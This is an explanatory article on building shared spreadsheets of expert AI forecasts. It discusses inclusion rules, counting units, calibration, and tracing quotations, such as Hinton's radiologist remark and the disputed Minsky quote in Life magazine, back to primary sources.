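# Compiling Expert AI Forecasts in Shared Spreadsheets: Sources, Dates and Record-Keeping

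## What a compiled record of AI forecasts is, and who has kept one

A compiled record of AI forecasts is a dataset of people's statements about the future of artificial intelligence, collected so that others can compare them and eventually check them. Most of these records are shared spreadsheets or long forum posts that one or two people maintain, often with additions and corrections from readers. The forecasters range from professors and company heads to science-fiction writers and anonymous social media accounts. They usually forecast when some capability will arrive, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Forecasters define AGI differently, however. Some records instead cover the probability of a catastrophe.

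Each row is an entry: one forecast by one forecaster, made on one date. A simple one can be built from the yearly lists that Jessica Taylor publishes on the discussion forum LessWrong under the name jessicata:

| Forecaster | Quotation | Statement date | Target date | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Gallagher | "I bet by this time next year we mostly don't use Adam anymore" | 30 October 2024 | 30 October 2025 | address of Gallagher's post |

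Adam is an algorithm that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The statement date is the day Gallagher made the forecast, the target date is the day by which it should have come true, and the horizon is the time between them, which here is one year. At the end of that year, Taylor graded the forecast "partially correct" because a rival algorithm called Muon had become popular, and the developers of two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, had trained with it. Gallagher's own verdict was "more mixed than I expected". The forecast named a specific algorithm and had a firm date, but its outcome was still open to dispute because "mostly" has no number attached and it is unclear who "we" are.

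Some people want thousands of such rows so they can check who has been right before. Others want to see how opinion is changing, or to find expert forecasts besides the two or three figures repeated most often.

### Some basic terms

Gallagher's bet is a harvested statement, a forecast that someone made publicly for their own reasons and that a compiler collected later. An elicited forecast is an answer to a fixed question, as in a survey or a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a typical example. The institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public how long a task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, AI would be able to finish four times out of five by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours, 3.5 hours and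 3 hours, respectively. These answers can be compared directly because every respondent answered the same question. They are also easy to check against a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still running, METR added a model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Gallagher's bet has no matching set of answers to compare it with and no such benchmark to check it against, but it was unprompted and concerns something Gallagher chose to stake a reputation on.

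Forecasts also differ in form. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", which gives a single date. Andrew Critch, whom Taylor quotes, put a 75% probability on AGI by the end of 2028, defining AGI as AI that can replace a human, for less money, in most jobs (weighted by the power those jobs carry). If 2029 ends and no computer has passed the test, Kurzweil was wrong. Critch's forecast is harder to check, because he left a 25% probability that AGI would not arrive in time, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether 75% was a sensible figure.

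Accuracy and calibration are different. Accuracy is how close forecasts came to what happened. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with forecasts for the following year, counts 33 of its 69 graded forecasts as full hits, which is a measure of accuracy. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave 70% should happen. Calculating it requires the stated probabilities as well as a list of hits and misses. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and of no use, for instance by answering 50% to a long run of questions of which half come true.

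In *Rating my AI predictions*, one forecaster reviews percentages set in March 2023 for both accuracy and calibration. Accuracy was decent, with only one forecast on the wrong side of 50% and a Brier score of 0.1575. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. The calibration graph, however, uses only seven forecasts spread over several percentages, too few to show whether events this person rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time. Checking that would ideally take hundreds of forecasts, which is a large part of why people compile them.

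### The main records

The earliest of the large collections is the MIRI dataset, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI and was then called the Singularity Institute. The institute commissioned and paid for a systematic literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who found 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala wanted those 95 to test whether experts' dates differ from amateurs', and whether people tend to predict AI just before their own deaths or always 15 to 25 years away, as is popularly suspected. Their analysis later needed a correction. Armstrong put the whole file online in *AI timeline prediction data*. It includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in the year 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by.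 An entry is evidence of what someone said on one day, but poor evidence of what they think now.

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on when advanced AI may arrive, later cut this file from 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also compares the collected statements with surveys of roughly similar people. The reason for the comparison was a suspicion that people who volunteer forecasts in public tend to be those "with exciting things to say or strong agendas", while surveys also reach less excited people. In three of seven surveys, the median dates were 7 to 23 years later than in the matching statements, and in the other four they were about the same. AI Impacts puts the typical gap at around a decade. That figure is rough because the groups are small and loosely matched, but its direction fits the suspicion.

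For some years there were few collections like the MIRI dataset. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*, complete to April 2017, lists ten surveys and only one collection of public statements. In 2019 a LessWrong member with no professional background in the subject posted a much bigger collection, a table of quotations from more than 800 experts. It began as an attempt to sort out what one show's guests believed about AGI and human extinction. The columns list the name, the year, the expected arrival of AGI, the speed of progress afterwards, the outlook for humanity, and the source. Many cells are empty because few people discuss all of these topics in one place, and most of those quoted gave neither a date nor a probability. The compiler remarked that a reader could find a respected expert in the table to support almost any view. The table is useful for looking up what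 a particular person said, but an average computed from it would be unreliable.

Three other records exist mainly to hold forecasters accountable. Metaculus, a website where a community of users forecasts world events, runs a feature that records predictions by politicians, executives and other prominent people about AI and other subjects. Metaculus' *[Updated] Public Figure Predictions* gives the purpose as "public accountability". Anyone who proposes a new figure must supply a direct quotation, the name of the news source, a link, the date of the prediction and at least one related Metaculus question. The site opens a page for that person after accepting three submissions. The related question, an unusual requirement, lets readers see what the community thought of the same event, and ideally it resolves on exactly the terms of the original claim. Metaculus still describes the feature as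 experimental. The user christian posted *Public Figures*, the page for proposing names, in May 2022.

Taylor's lists began as private email reminders, each set for the day a prediction about AI fell due so that Taylor could point out whether it had come true. Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions* turned that year's reminders into a public list ordered by target date. Taylor has since published a new list each year and graded the forecasts that have expired. Taylor calls the latest list a "convenience sample", meaning that it contains the predictions Taylor came across and thought specific enough to test.

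The State of AI Report differs from all of these in that the forecasters keep the record themselves. Since 2018 they have published 78 forecasts, each meant to be checkable within about a year, and they mark each one a hit, a partial or a miss in the following year's edition. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) offers the whole set for download, one row per forecast, with the original wording, the verdict and any reason given for it. Self-grading is an obvious weakness, which the team concedes, telling readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". But the file includes every forecast, even the dull and embarrassing ones, whereas people who collect forecasts afterwards can't guarantee a complete set.

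To show how opinions change, a record needs repeated forecasts from the same people. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows fifteen forecasters between 2023 and April 2026, including the heads of two AI companies, several independent researchers, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, a forecasting company. Each had to have published at least two precise forecasts, with some range of uncertainty, for AGI defined roughly as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The compiler admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, and the chart rounds every forecast to one of four dates. The compiler also notes that most famous people in AI don't qualify because they seldom make specific predictions or update the ones they make.

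### The 2008 survey and the case for compiling

Michael Aird makes the fullest argument for keeping such a record in *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), which he wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post announced a spreadsheet of every quantitative estimate he could find of the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, from AI or any other cause. Aird was willing to bet that most of his readers had seen one particular source's estimate of extinction risk by 2100. He believed that estimate had contributed to his own change of career, and thought it might have influenced major decisions of theirs.

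*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes an informal questionnaire that asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guesses. The median guess was 19% for human extinction before 2100 and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. The report does not give the number of respondents, but Aird found elsewhere that there were thirteen. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, in which case the true medians were lower.

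Twelve years later, people were still citing the survey. Aird thought this was because few other estimates were visible, and that the scarcity could do harm. People deciding which dangers to work on had too little information. They were also liable to anchor on the first number they had heard, staying close to it in their own estimates, and to get caught in information cascades, in which people repeat a figure because others have repeated it and the repetition looks like support. He expected the same to happen over the next dozen years with the estimates in a book the philosopher Toby Ord had just published. He proposed showing readers many estimates together to throw "anchors in many directions", in the hope that their effects would partly cancel.

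Aird took many of his entries from the appendix to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020). Beard, Rowe and Fox had spent several years reviewing 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard to judge the methods behind them. For a while Aird wondered whether the appendix made his own database pointless. He decided it did not, because he had seen the 2008 figures many times but had never seen most of the estimates in the appendix. Beard, Rowe and Fox had also noticed that researchers kept citing poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed. A shared sheet can help people find estimates that hardly anyone is looking at. At least one reader, who was preparing a study for the Estonian parliament's think-tank, wrote to Aird that he had found sources through the database that he had not seen before.

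It is less certain that the anchors cancel. They do so only if the errors run in different directions, and Aird points out that people who estimate the risk of extinction are typically especially worried about it. Several dozen estimates from one group of worried people could well sway a reader more than a single estimate did. Aird also hoped that a collection would reveal large disagreements. That does not depend on the errors being independent, and the case for it is strong. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza sets off a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, and someone who had read only one would not have known they disagreed.

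Aird's post links first to a copy of the spreadsheet with the estimates removed, and then to the full database, so that readers can write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. Armstrong had similarly released two versions of the MIRI data, one with his interpretations of each forecast and one without, and asked anyone who wanted to make their own interpretations to use the second.

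The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, now presents the two risk databases together as a tool for researchers. CSER's *Databases of existential risk estimates* warns users not to "blindly repeat these estimates as facts", and not to produce new ones without thinking about their purpose and the harm they might do. The centre is especially wary of using the estimates in very public settings, because even careful coverage can give a less careful writer a sensational number. It also advises against combining estimates without first working out how they overlap, since they come from different methods and cover different parts of a risk. For example, the 2008 survey gives a 4% chance of extinction from all wars and a 1% chance from all nuclear wars. The first figure already includes the second, so adding them would count nuclear war twice.

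## Deciding which statements go in

Before collecting anything, a compiler has to decide what counts as a forecast, whose forecasts to include, what each row will hold and where to look. If the compiler makes these decisions during collection, early and late rows will follow different rules, and later users won't be able to tell which rules apply to which rows.

### What counts as a forecast

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction very broadly as anything that "constrains our expectation of the future", so a statement can count without giving a date. Their definition includes the economist Robin Hanson's claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment, and the physicist David Deutsch's claim that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of epistemology. But Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of the MIRI dataset used only the dated predictions.

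A broad definition leaves out little, and a conditional claim can become checkable later if its condition is met. But the compiler has to do a lot of interpreting. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting a checkable claim even from a philosophical argument. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that the machine's own logic cannot prove. Armstrong and Sotala would replace this with the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for the programmers of advanced AI. They accept that the original author may disagree with such a version. That hardly matters for a study of arguments, but it matters a good deal in a spreadsheet that lists the claim under Lucas's name, because the compiler would be crediting him with a forecast he never made.

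Metaculus accepts only testable claims. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, also prefers specific forecasts, especially near-term ones, because they can be graded sooner. This selection leaves people who speak vaguely out of the record, however influential they are.

The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks 56 "predictions" by three well-known writers on AI, shows why the rule needs to be written down. One entry gives about an 80% chance that AI will play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026, which is a forecast. Another is the claim that deploying current models as agents is riskier than training larger ones, which is a judgement about risk with no event or date. A third is that no major AI lab has committed a definite share of its computing power or labour to alignment work for the period when AI automates research. This describes the present, and the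 site lists it as still true. Counting such a row as a hit raises the forecaster's hit rate without showing any foresight.

Offhand remarks are harder to classify. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that experts at first seemed to underpredict AI progress even more than other forecasters did, but a year later had done better than the generalists. The first impression came from informal hallway conversations, and the second from formal numerical forecasts. The post attributes the difference partly to effort and partly to selection, since experts who bother to register a forecast may be the better ones. A compiler can still include offhand remarks, but a column for the setting (paper, interview, social media post, conversation) takes little work and lets users separate them from formal forecasts.

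A workable rule is to include a statement on the main sheet only if it describes an event that an outsider could recognise and gives a date or a probability. All other statements go on a second sheet.

### Who counts as an expert

Publication is the easiest test of expertise to apply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Two compilers who apply this test to the same venues should get the same list. The test excludes company heads who don't publish, along with most economists and professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a wider panel of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, key technical staff at the leading AI companies and influential policy experts. That mix suits questions about AI's effects on the economy, but someone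 has to judge who is prominent or influential.

Armstrong and Sotala counted people with expertise in AI research, software development and similar fields as experts, and journalists, writers and amateurs as non-experts, which gave 62 expert predictions and 33 others. They also thought that chief executives, historians and physicists would generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. A compiler today has to decide whether that applies to the chief executive of an AI company, who may have no research background but has seen models that the public hasn't.

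AI Impacts sorted the same people into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others, and acknowledged that the categories were ambiguous. The choice of which groups to include makes a large difference to the result. Among statements made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the other AI researchers, although the groups had only 13 and 16 members. AI Impacts suspects that selection bias makes experts expect human-level AI too soon, perhaps by decades, and that this bias is strongest among AGI researchers. People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to go into the field. A strict definition of expertise may therefore make the sample both more knowledgeable and more biased.

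Some records instead choose people for their influence. Metaculus invites people who propose a new public figure to explain what makes that person worth tracking. This suits a record meant to test whether influential people deserve to be believed, but the average of its forecasts is not an estimate of informed opinion. For most purposes, it is better to record each person's job, employer and field on the day of the statement than to label them "expert" or "non-expert", so that users can decide for themselves who counts as an expert.

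### What one entry is

A row for each forecast keeps separate predictions apart, though a row for each person would be easier to browse and a row for each source would be quicker to fill in. Taylor quotes Nikola Jurkovic as expecting the automation of AI research by the end of 2028 and AI that beats humans at more than 95% of current intellectual labour by the end of 2029. One could come true without the other, so they need two rows, with a shared label to show that they came from the same statement and aren't independent.

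Revisions need their own rows too. The AI Prophecy Index has a single entry for the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the longest software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026. In January she gave a median of 24 hours, and in March she raised it to more than 100 hours. If the answer is 50 hours, the January figure will be too low and the March figure too high, and one row can't record both results.

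Adding up different units causes much greater confusion. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, an article from the technology research company AIMultiple that was last updated in November 2026, advertises an analysis of 10,000 predictions about AGI. It lists more than 6,000 participants in 11 surveys, 18 individual researchers, and 3,900 predictions from the forecasting sites Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus. The figure of 10,000 appears to be the sum of these participants, researchers and predictions.

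The survey answers are elicited forecasts, whereas most of the named individuals' forecasts are harvested statements. The article gives 1,800, 180 and 1,900 participants for three current Metaculus questions. One user can answer several questions, so those 3,880 answers could have come from as few as 1,900 people. The questions also use different thresholds for AI, and the Metaculus community's forecast dates range from 2028 to 2033.

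Other totals for the same material would be equally defensible. AIMultiple offers 274 data points for download. Its article mentions 18 individuals but lists 14, and it refers to 11 surveys in the introduction but 10 peer-reviewed papers in its description of methods. The list of 14 people contains more than 14 forecasts, since it includes two from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January 2026 he gave an even chance of AGI by 2030, and in October 2026 he gave a shorter estimate of two to three years.

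Even if the individual figures are correct, a total of "10,000 predictions" doesn't show how many people made them or how many separate judgements they represent. If every respondent counted equally, the survey of 2,778 researchers would outweigh the 18 individuals by about 150 to 1. A compiler can avoid the problem by keeping survey results on a separate sheet, with the number of respondents, and by entering a community forecast as one row, with the community listed as the forecaster.

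### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts had to apply rules like these to a finished file when it edited the MIRI dataset. The number of dated predictions fell from 95 to 65, but the editors also added some they knew were missing, so they must have removed more than 30.

Armstrong had entered some large surveys as the median expert's answer, so a survey of many people had the same weight as one person's remark. AI Impacts removed these rows because it thought survey medians and individual public statements were different enough to consider separately. This removed some of the file's most representative evidence, but AI Impacts was also collecting surveys elsewhere. One set of interviews with researchers, by Alexander Kruel, fell somewhere between a survey and a collection of statements, and AI Impacts kept it in both the file and the survey collection.

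When the same prediction appears in two sources, keeping both counts one judgement twice. Deleting one is safe only if it is a copy, since a person who gives the same date in two interviews a year apart has made two forecasts. It also helps to keep the link from the deleted row in case the other source disappears.

The strictest rule removed predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. This stops a futurist who gives a date in every interview from counting for more than a professor who gave one once. But it also removes evidence of people changing their minds, so FutureSearch's chart of changing forecasts would have only one point per person. The published rule doesn't specify whether the earlier or later prediction stays, which determines the recorded date for anyone whose views have changed. A compiler can avoid the same imbalance by keeping every row and using one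 per person when calculating an average.

AI Impacts also removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI. This makes the remaining dates more comparable, but it relies on the editor's reading of what the forecaster meant. Armstrong had also accepted dates for partial AI and for superintelligent AI, reasoning that there were roughly as many of one as of the other.

Finally, the editors removed data that seemed to have been collected in a biased way if they could not correct the bias. For example, a list of failed predictions compiled to mock the field would make forecasters look worse than they are. But almost every batch of public statements is somewhat biased, so an editor could use this rule to remove a batch whose dates are inconvenient. Additions could also bias the file, because editors are most familiar with predictions that circulate among the people they read.

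AI Impacts handled this risk fairly well by moving the deleted entries to the last sheet of the file, most of them with an explanation, so readers can reverse a deletion they disagree with. But they could not repeat the whole edit from the published rules, because the rules include a catch-all for entries removed "for other similar reasons".

After these changes, the median date for human-level AI was still 2030, but the mean moved from 2040 to 2046 because fewer ordinary dates remained to offset a few very distant ones, such as Armstrong's own 2207. Removing 30 entries that averaged exactly 2030 would by itself raise the mean to between 2044 and 2045, so the shift is hardly evidence that the deleted forecasters were notably more optimistic. AI Impacts' interpretation of the statements affected the median more than the deletions did. Its minPY measure, the earliest year at which a statement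 implies AI is more likely than not, has a median of 2037.

AI Impacts did not recheck Armstrong and Sotala's conclusions on the smaller file, partly because those conclusions rested on judgements such as whether there was a "visible difference" between experts and non-experts. Some of the conclusions may therefore not hold for the smaller file, even though the median was stable.

### Where to search

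Convenience samples such as Taylor's yearly lists take little work to compile and include people who wouldn't appear on any official list. One reader found the 2025 list more interesting than the predictions on Manifold, perhaps because it wasn't limited to predictions that someone had turned into a market. Most of the graded forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI progress, but Taylor notes that people who make notable near-term forecasts are more likely to expect impressive AI soon, so the list can't show whether forecasters in general were too optimistic.

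Even when a search is thorough, readers can't tell how many predictions it missed if it has no stated limits. For example, *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) describes the MIRI dataset and the surveys that AI Impacts had gathered as "all the public predictions of AI that we know of".

A search frame removes much of the doubt. The compiler fixes a list of people, outlets and dates in advance, then reads everything inside it or a random sample. Five students at Hamilton College did this for political pundits in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, 2011), which covered September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included a US presidential election. They listed the ten most widely read liberal columnists, the top ten conservatives and the top two independents. They then counted the guests on three Sunday television shows and added the 36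 who had appeared at least five times. Two people were on both lists, which left 56 names, and the students used a random number generator to assign five names to each of them.

The students read 20 randomly chosen columns by each columnist. For television, they read every appearance, or a random 20 if there were more than 20. They replaced anyone who had fewer than five testable predictions with another randomly chosen person, which kept the sample usable but biased it towards people who predict a lot.

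The students found predictions using a dictionary of predictive words, each rated from 1 (no chance of happening) to 5 (certain), with 3 for a hedge. They dropped "would" because speakers mostly used it for hypotheticals. They coded outcomes as 1 if the event did not happen and 5 if it did, and left out conditional predictions whose condition was never met. Two students coded each pundit separately and then agreed on a final list. They flagged repeated predictions but kept them in. This hurt the record of Senator Lindsey Graham, who repeatedly predicted, in different ways, that John McCain would win, and 27 of his 41 predictions were wrong. Under the ten-year rule that AI Impacts used, he would have had only one entry.

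Of the 26 people in the final sample, six did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse and 16 did neither. Several of the 16 had made ten or fewer testable predictions, too few for a clear result. The students drew 25 of the names at random and added the columnist George Will because he was so prominent. He was one of the four who did worse, although he was right 18 times and wrong 14 times. His other 16 predictions were hedges, which the test counted as failures. The students also calculated the probability of exactly 18 correct predictions, whereas the usual test uses the probability of 18 or fewer. On the usual test his p-value is about 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 limit, while the other nine significant results still stand.

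Hamilton College's press release, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, has different totals from the paper: nine people did better than a coin toss, two did worse and 14 did neither. These add up to 25, but the release gives the sample as 26. A compiler citing the study should take the numbers from the paper.

The Hamilton frame also covered only one election season, a problem that random selection could not fix. The Democrats won that season, and the students acknowledge that Democratic politicians such as Chuck Schumer scored well partly because they had backed their own side. A frame for AI forecasts would need to cover enough time that one surprising year did not decide who looked good. It could be every episode of four named podcasts over three years, with a note of the episodes that contained no forecast. Forecasts found outside the frame can go in the same sheet if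 a column marks them, so that users can leave them out when they calculate how often people were right.

### People who never agreed to be scored

Like the pundits, most people in records of AI forecasts did not volunteer. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a LessWrong post of 28 March 2026, argues that this is why someone should track them. It says the most influential voices currently face almost no accountability because they never joined a forecasting platform, and that forecasters benefit from being vague because vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. The post proposes a website where readers could look up anyone they might defer to and see that person's whole history of predictions, from forecasting platforms as well as interviews, posts and podcasts. Members of the public could submit predictions for moderators to check.

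The post would therefore include vague predictions, either by making them specific or by giving a rough verdict and marking it as uncertain. That addresses the incentive, but it means grading people on a compiler's interpretation of their words. Some statements were also never sincere forecasts. Donaldson and colleagues thought Governor Ed Rendell's predictions sounded like party rhetoric, and excused him because he was probably obliged to support his side. A company head who is raising money may be in a similar position. Scoring such statements still helps people decide whether to believe them, though they may learn little about what the speaker privately expected.

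Other objections concern the readers. The post credits Thomas Larsen with the worry that reputation scores cause deference cascades, in which people adjust to one another's records and stop examining the arguments. The post proposes admitting only inside views, meaning forecasts that people reached by their own reasoning, but a moderator would have trouble telling these apart from borrowed opinions. Someone could also build a good record, use it to sway opinion and then make a bad prediction at the worst possible moment. The post describes this risk as manageable and says it is greatest if people trust very few highly rated forecasters, which it calls bad practice anyway. But a site that gives priority to "the most important people" would encourage that practice, particularly if it ranked them.

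These are stronger arguments against league tables than against keeping the record. The statements are already public, and without a record people will judge forecasters from memory, which favours whoever is best at reminding others of their successes. The people in the record should be quoted accurately and have a way to reply. When the Hamilton students presented their results, Howard Wolfson, one of the pundits they had scored, sent in a question over Twitter, according to Hamilton College's *Talking Heads or a Coin Flip*. The comments under Taylor's 2025 list have already been used for replies and corrections. One forecaster pointed out that a quoted prediction had not yet expired and supplied its original terms, about 75% by 1 February 2026. Another reader asked where the list's 2035 forecast for the research group Forethought had come from, and Taylor, who had misread the source, replaced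 the entry.

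## Tracing a quote to its speaker and keeping the source

Taylor had Forethought's text to hand and still misread it. Forethought expected a century of progress in ten years once AI had become powerful enough, as a reader of jessicata's 2025 list pointed out, and Taylor had started the ten years in 2025. Most compilers begin further from the source than that. They find a quotation in a news story, a social media post or someone else's list, and anyone who copied it along the way may have dropped a word or changed a name. The compiler has to work back to the primary source, meaning the recording, transcript, post, paper or book in which the forecaster made the statement. The steps are:

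1. Copy the quotation as found, and note where.
2. Follow its citations back, one at a time, to the recording or to the text that the forecaster published.
3. Read or listen to the passage around it, including the question if someone asked one.
4. Copy the words afresh from the primary source, keeping every "maybe", "about" and "I think".
5. Mark each cut with an ellipsis and put each added word in square brackets.
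6. Write down the page number or timestamp.
7. Save an archive copy, which is a stored, dated copy that survives if the original changes or disappears.

### Hinton's remark about radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made one of the most quoted forecasts about AI and jobs. According to the *Geoffrey Hinton* entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists failed AI predictions, he told people to stop training radiologists and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The entry gives 2021 as the due date and marks the forecast as incorrect.

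Its source line names a conference in Toronto. The Creative Destruction Lab, which organised it, dates the conference to 27 October 2016, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, has posted a video of Hinton speaking. Gans remembers that nobody on stage challenged Hinton, although two other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were with him.

Hinton's reason was that the software would get a lot more experience. He then added a hedge: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The New Republic prints the hedge but replaces the reason with an ellipsis. With the hedge included, the forecast runs to October 2026. Anyone who graded Hinton in 2022 from the website's entry would have marked him wrong with four years left on his longer estimate.

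The entry also explains the failure by noting that the US now has more radiologists than before. But Hinton forecast that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and "stop training radiologists" was his advice. Gans separates the two, and a compiler can do the same by logging the forecast and keeping the advice in a notes column.

Other copies alter the quote in other ways. The podcast Data Skeptic keeps the hedge but runs separate sentences together without marking the cuts. It also has "in five years" where most versions have "within five years", which changes the meaning, because "within" sets a deadline and "in" gives an approximate date. A forum comment in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* has nearly the whole remark, and its writer rightly labels the wording "slightly paraphrased", since it is quoted from memory.

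The worst citation trail starts with a 2017 editorial in a radiology journal, *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*, in which Siegel and Schilling write that Hinton "tweeted" the forecast and quote it with the hashtag #deeplearning. Their footnote leads to a *New Yorker* article in which Hinton makes much the same forecast in conversation with the writer, including the ten-year hedge. The hashtag suggests that the "tweet" was somebody else's summary of his conference remark. A compiler who trusted the editorial would record the wrong medium and wording, and would omit the hedge.

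Asking the speaker is of limited help. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. In a 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore" in about five years. He also said he had not thought of it as a public statement, because it was "just a lecture at a hospital".

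The video shows a conference. Hinton may be remembering a different occasion, since he told the conference that he had already said this at a hospital, where it was poorly received. If so, the date and wording of that earlier statement are unknown. His later explanations belong in the notes. They are poor evidence of what he said but reasonable evidence of what he meant, although years of criticism may have shaped them.

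### Ranking the sources

A column for the type of source tells users how far to trust the wording of each entry. From best to worst, the types are roughly these:

| Type of source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Recording of the forecaster, or a text the forecaster published | The compiler cuts too much or misses a joke |
| Full transcript | Misheard words, no tone of voice |
| Report by someone who was present or did the interview | The reporter condenses, embellishes or invents |
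| Article or book that quotes an earlier source | Lost hedges, unmarked cuts |
| Another compiler's dataset | The other compiler's interpretation passes for the forecaster's words |
| Repost without a source | Nobody can check it |

A recording is a better source than a transcript, even one that looks complete. In the online transcript of the Big Technology interview, the interviewer asks Hinton "so you're saying I'm a radiologist prediction, I'm just early", which can't be what anyone said. A transcript is best used to find the right passage in the recording, which takes seconds here because the transcript has a timestamp beside every turn.

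Metaculus's submission rules require a direct quotation and a link to its news source. This excludes the bottom row of the table, but submitters don't have to find a source higher up than a news article. The quotation should highlight the "most salient and essential elements" of the prediction, but the rules don't require the surrounding passage, a timestamp or an archive copy. The shortened version of Hinton's remark would meet all these requirements. Asking for the sentences before and after the quotation would have shown that the remark had been shortened, with little extra work for the submitter.

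A compiler could go further and accept only primary sources. That would keep out most of the errors in this section, but it would also have excluded much of the MIRI dataset. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that much of that dataset was compiled without access to primary sources. He had often found discrepancies between primary and secondary sources on AI forecasts, and suggested checking the dataset against the originals. The untraced rows can stay in the meantime. If a column records the type of source, a user can calculate a result with all the rows and again with only the well-sourced ones to see whether it changes.

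Some of that checking would be quick. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the AI Impacts version and found that 23 came from Alexander Kruel's interviews, most of which are on LessWrong. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and five from the earliest AI scientists. (He gives 29 for the rest, which must be a slip for 19, as the groups would otherwise add up to 75.)

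### Minsky, Darrach and *Life* magazine

The MIRI dataset lists Brad Darrach, a journalist, as a predictor. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published his article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) writes that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. When Darrach checked this with other researchers, many thought Minsky's timetable a little wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

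Darrach was reporting what he said others had told him, so his name belongs in a column for the reporter. The MIRI file instead lists him as the forecaster and labels him "expert authority". Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, includes him among people who seem misclassified if that label is meant for AI researchers. She thinks the label may also cover non-experts who relied on experts, which would describe Darrach well. But a user who sorts the file by name will still find the forecast under Darrach, with no mention of the dispute over whether Minsky made it.

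Putting Minsky's name in the forecaster column doesn't establish that he made the forecast either. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* names him as the forecaster, with a due date of 1978 and the source "Interview Life Magazine", but omits his denial of the quotation. Muehlhauser found three accounts of the denial. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Daniel Crevier, in another history of AI, writes that Minsky "vehemently" denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print and issued a letter against the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky himself called the quotation "made up".

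There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of Shakey, had spent a lot of time with Darrach, and told McCorduck that many of the direct quotes were "imaginary or completely out of context". He said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were switching from one computer to another throughout his visit, yet the article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor after the robot. It also misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon for months at a time, when according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor.

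However, Minsky and Raphael both had reason to disown an embarrassing article. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. This is also hard to confirm, because the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that joke is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy making one like it is from 1977. But three years before the *Life* article, Minsky had written that the problem of AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". A forecast of three to eight years would have been a drastic change of mind, and *Life* is the only source for it.

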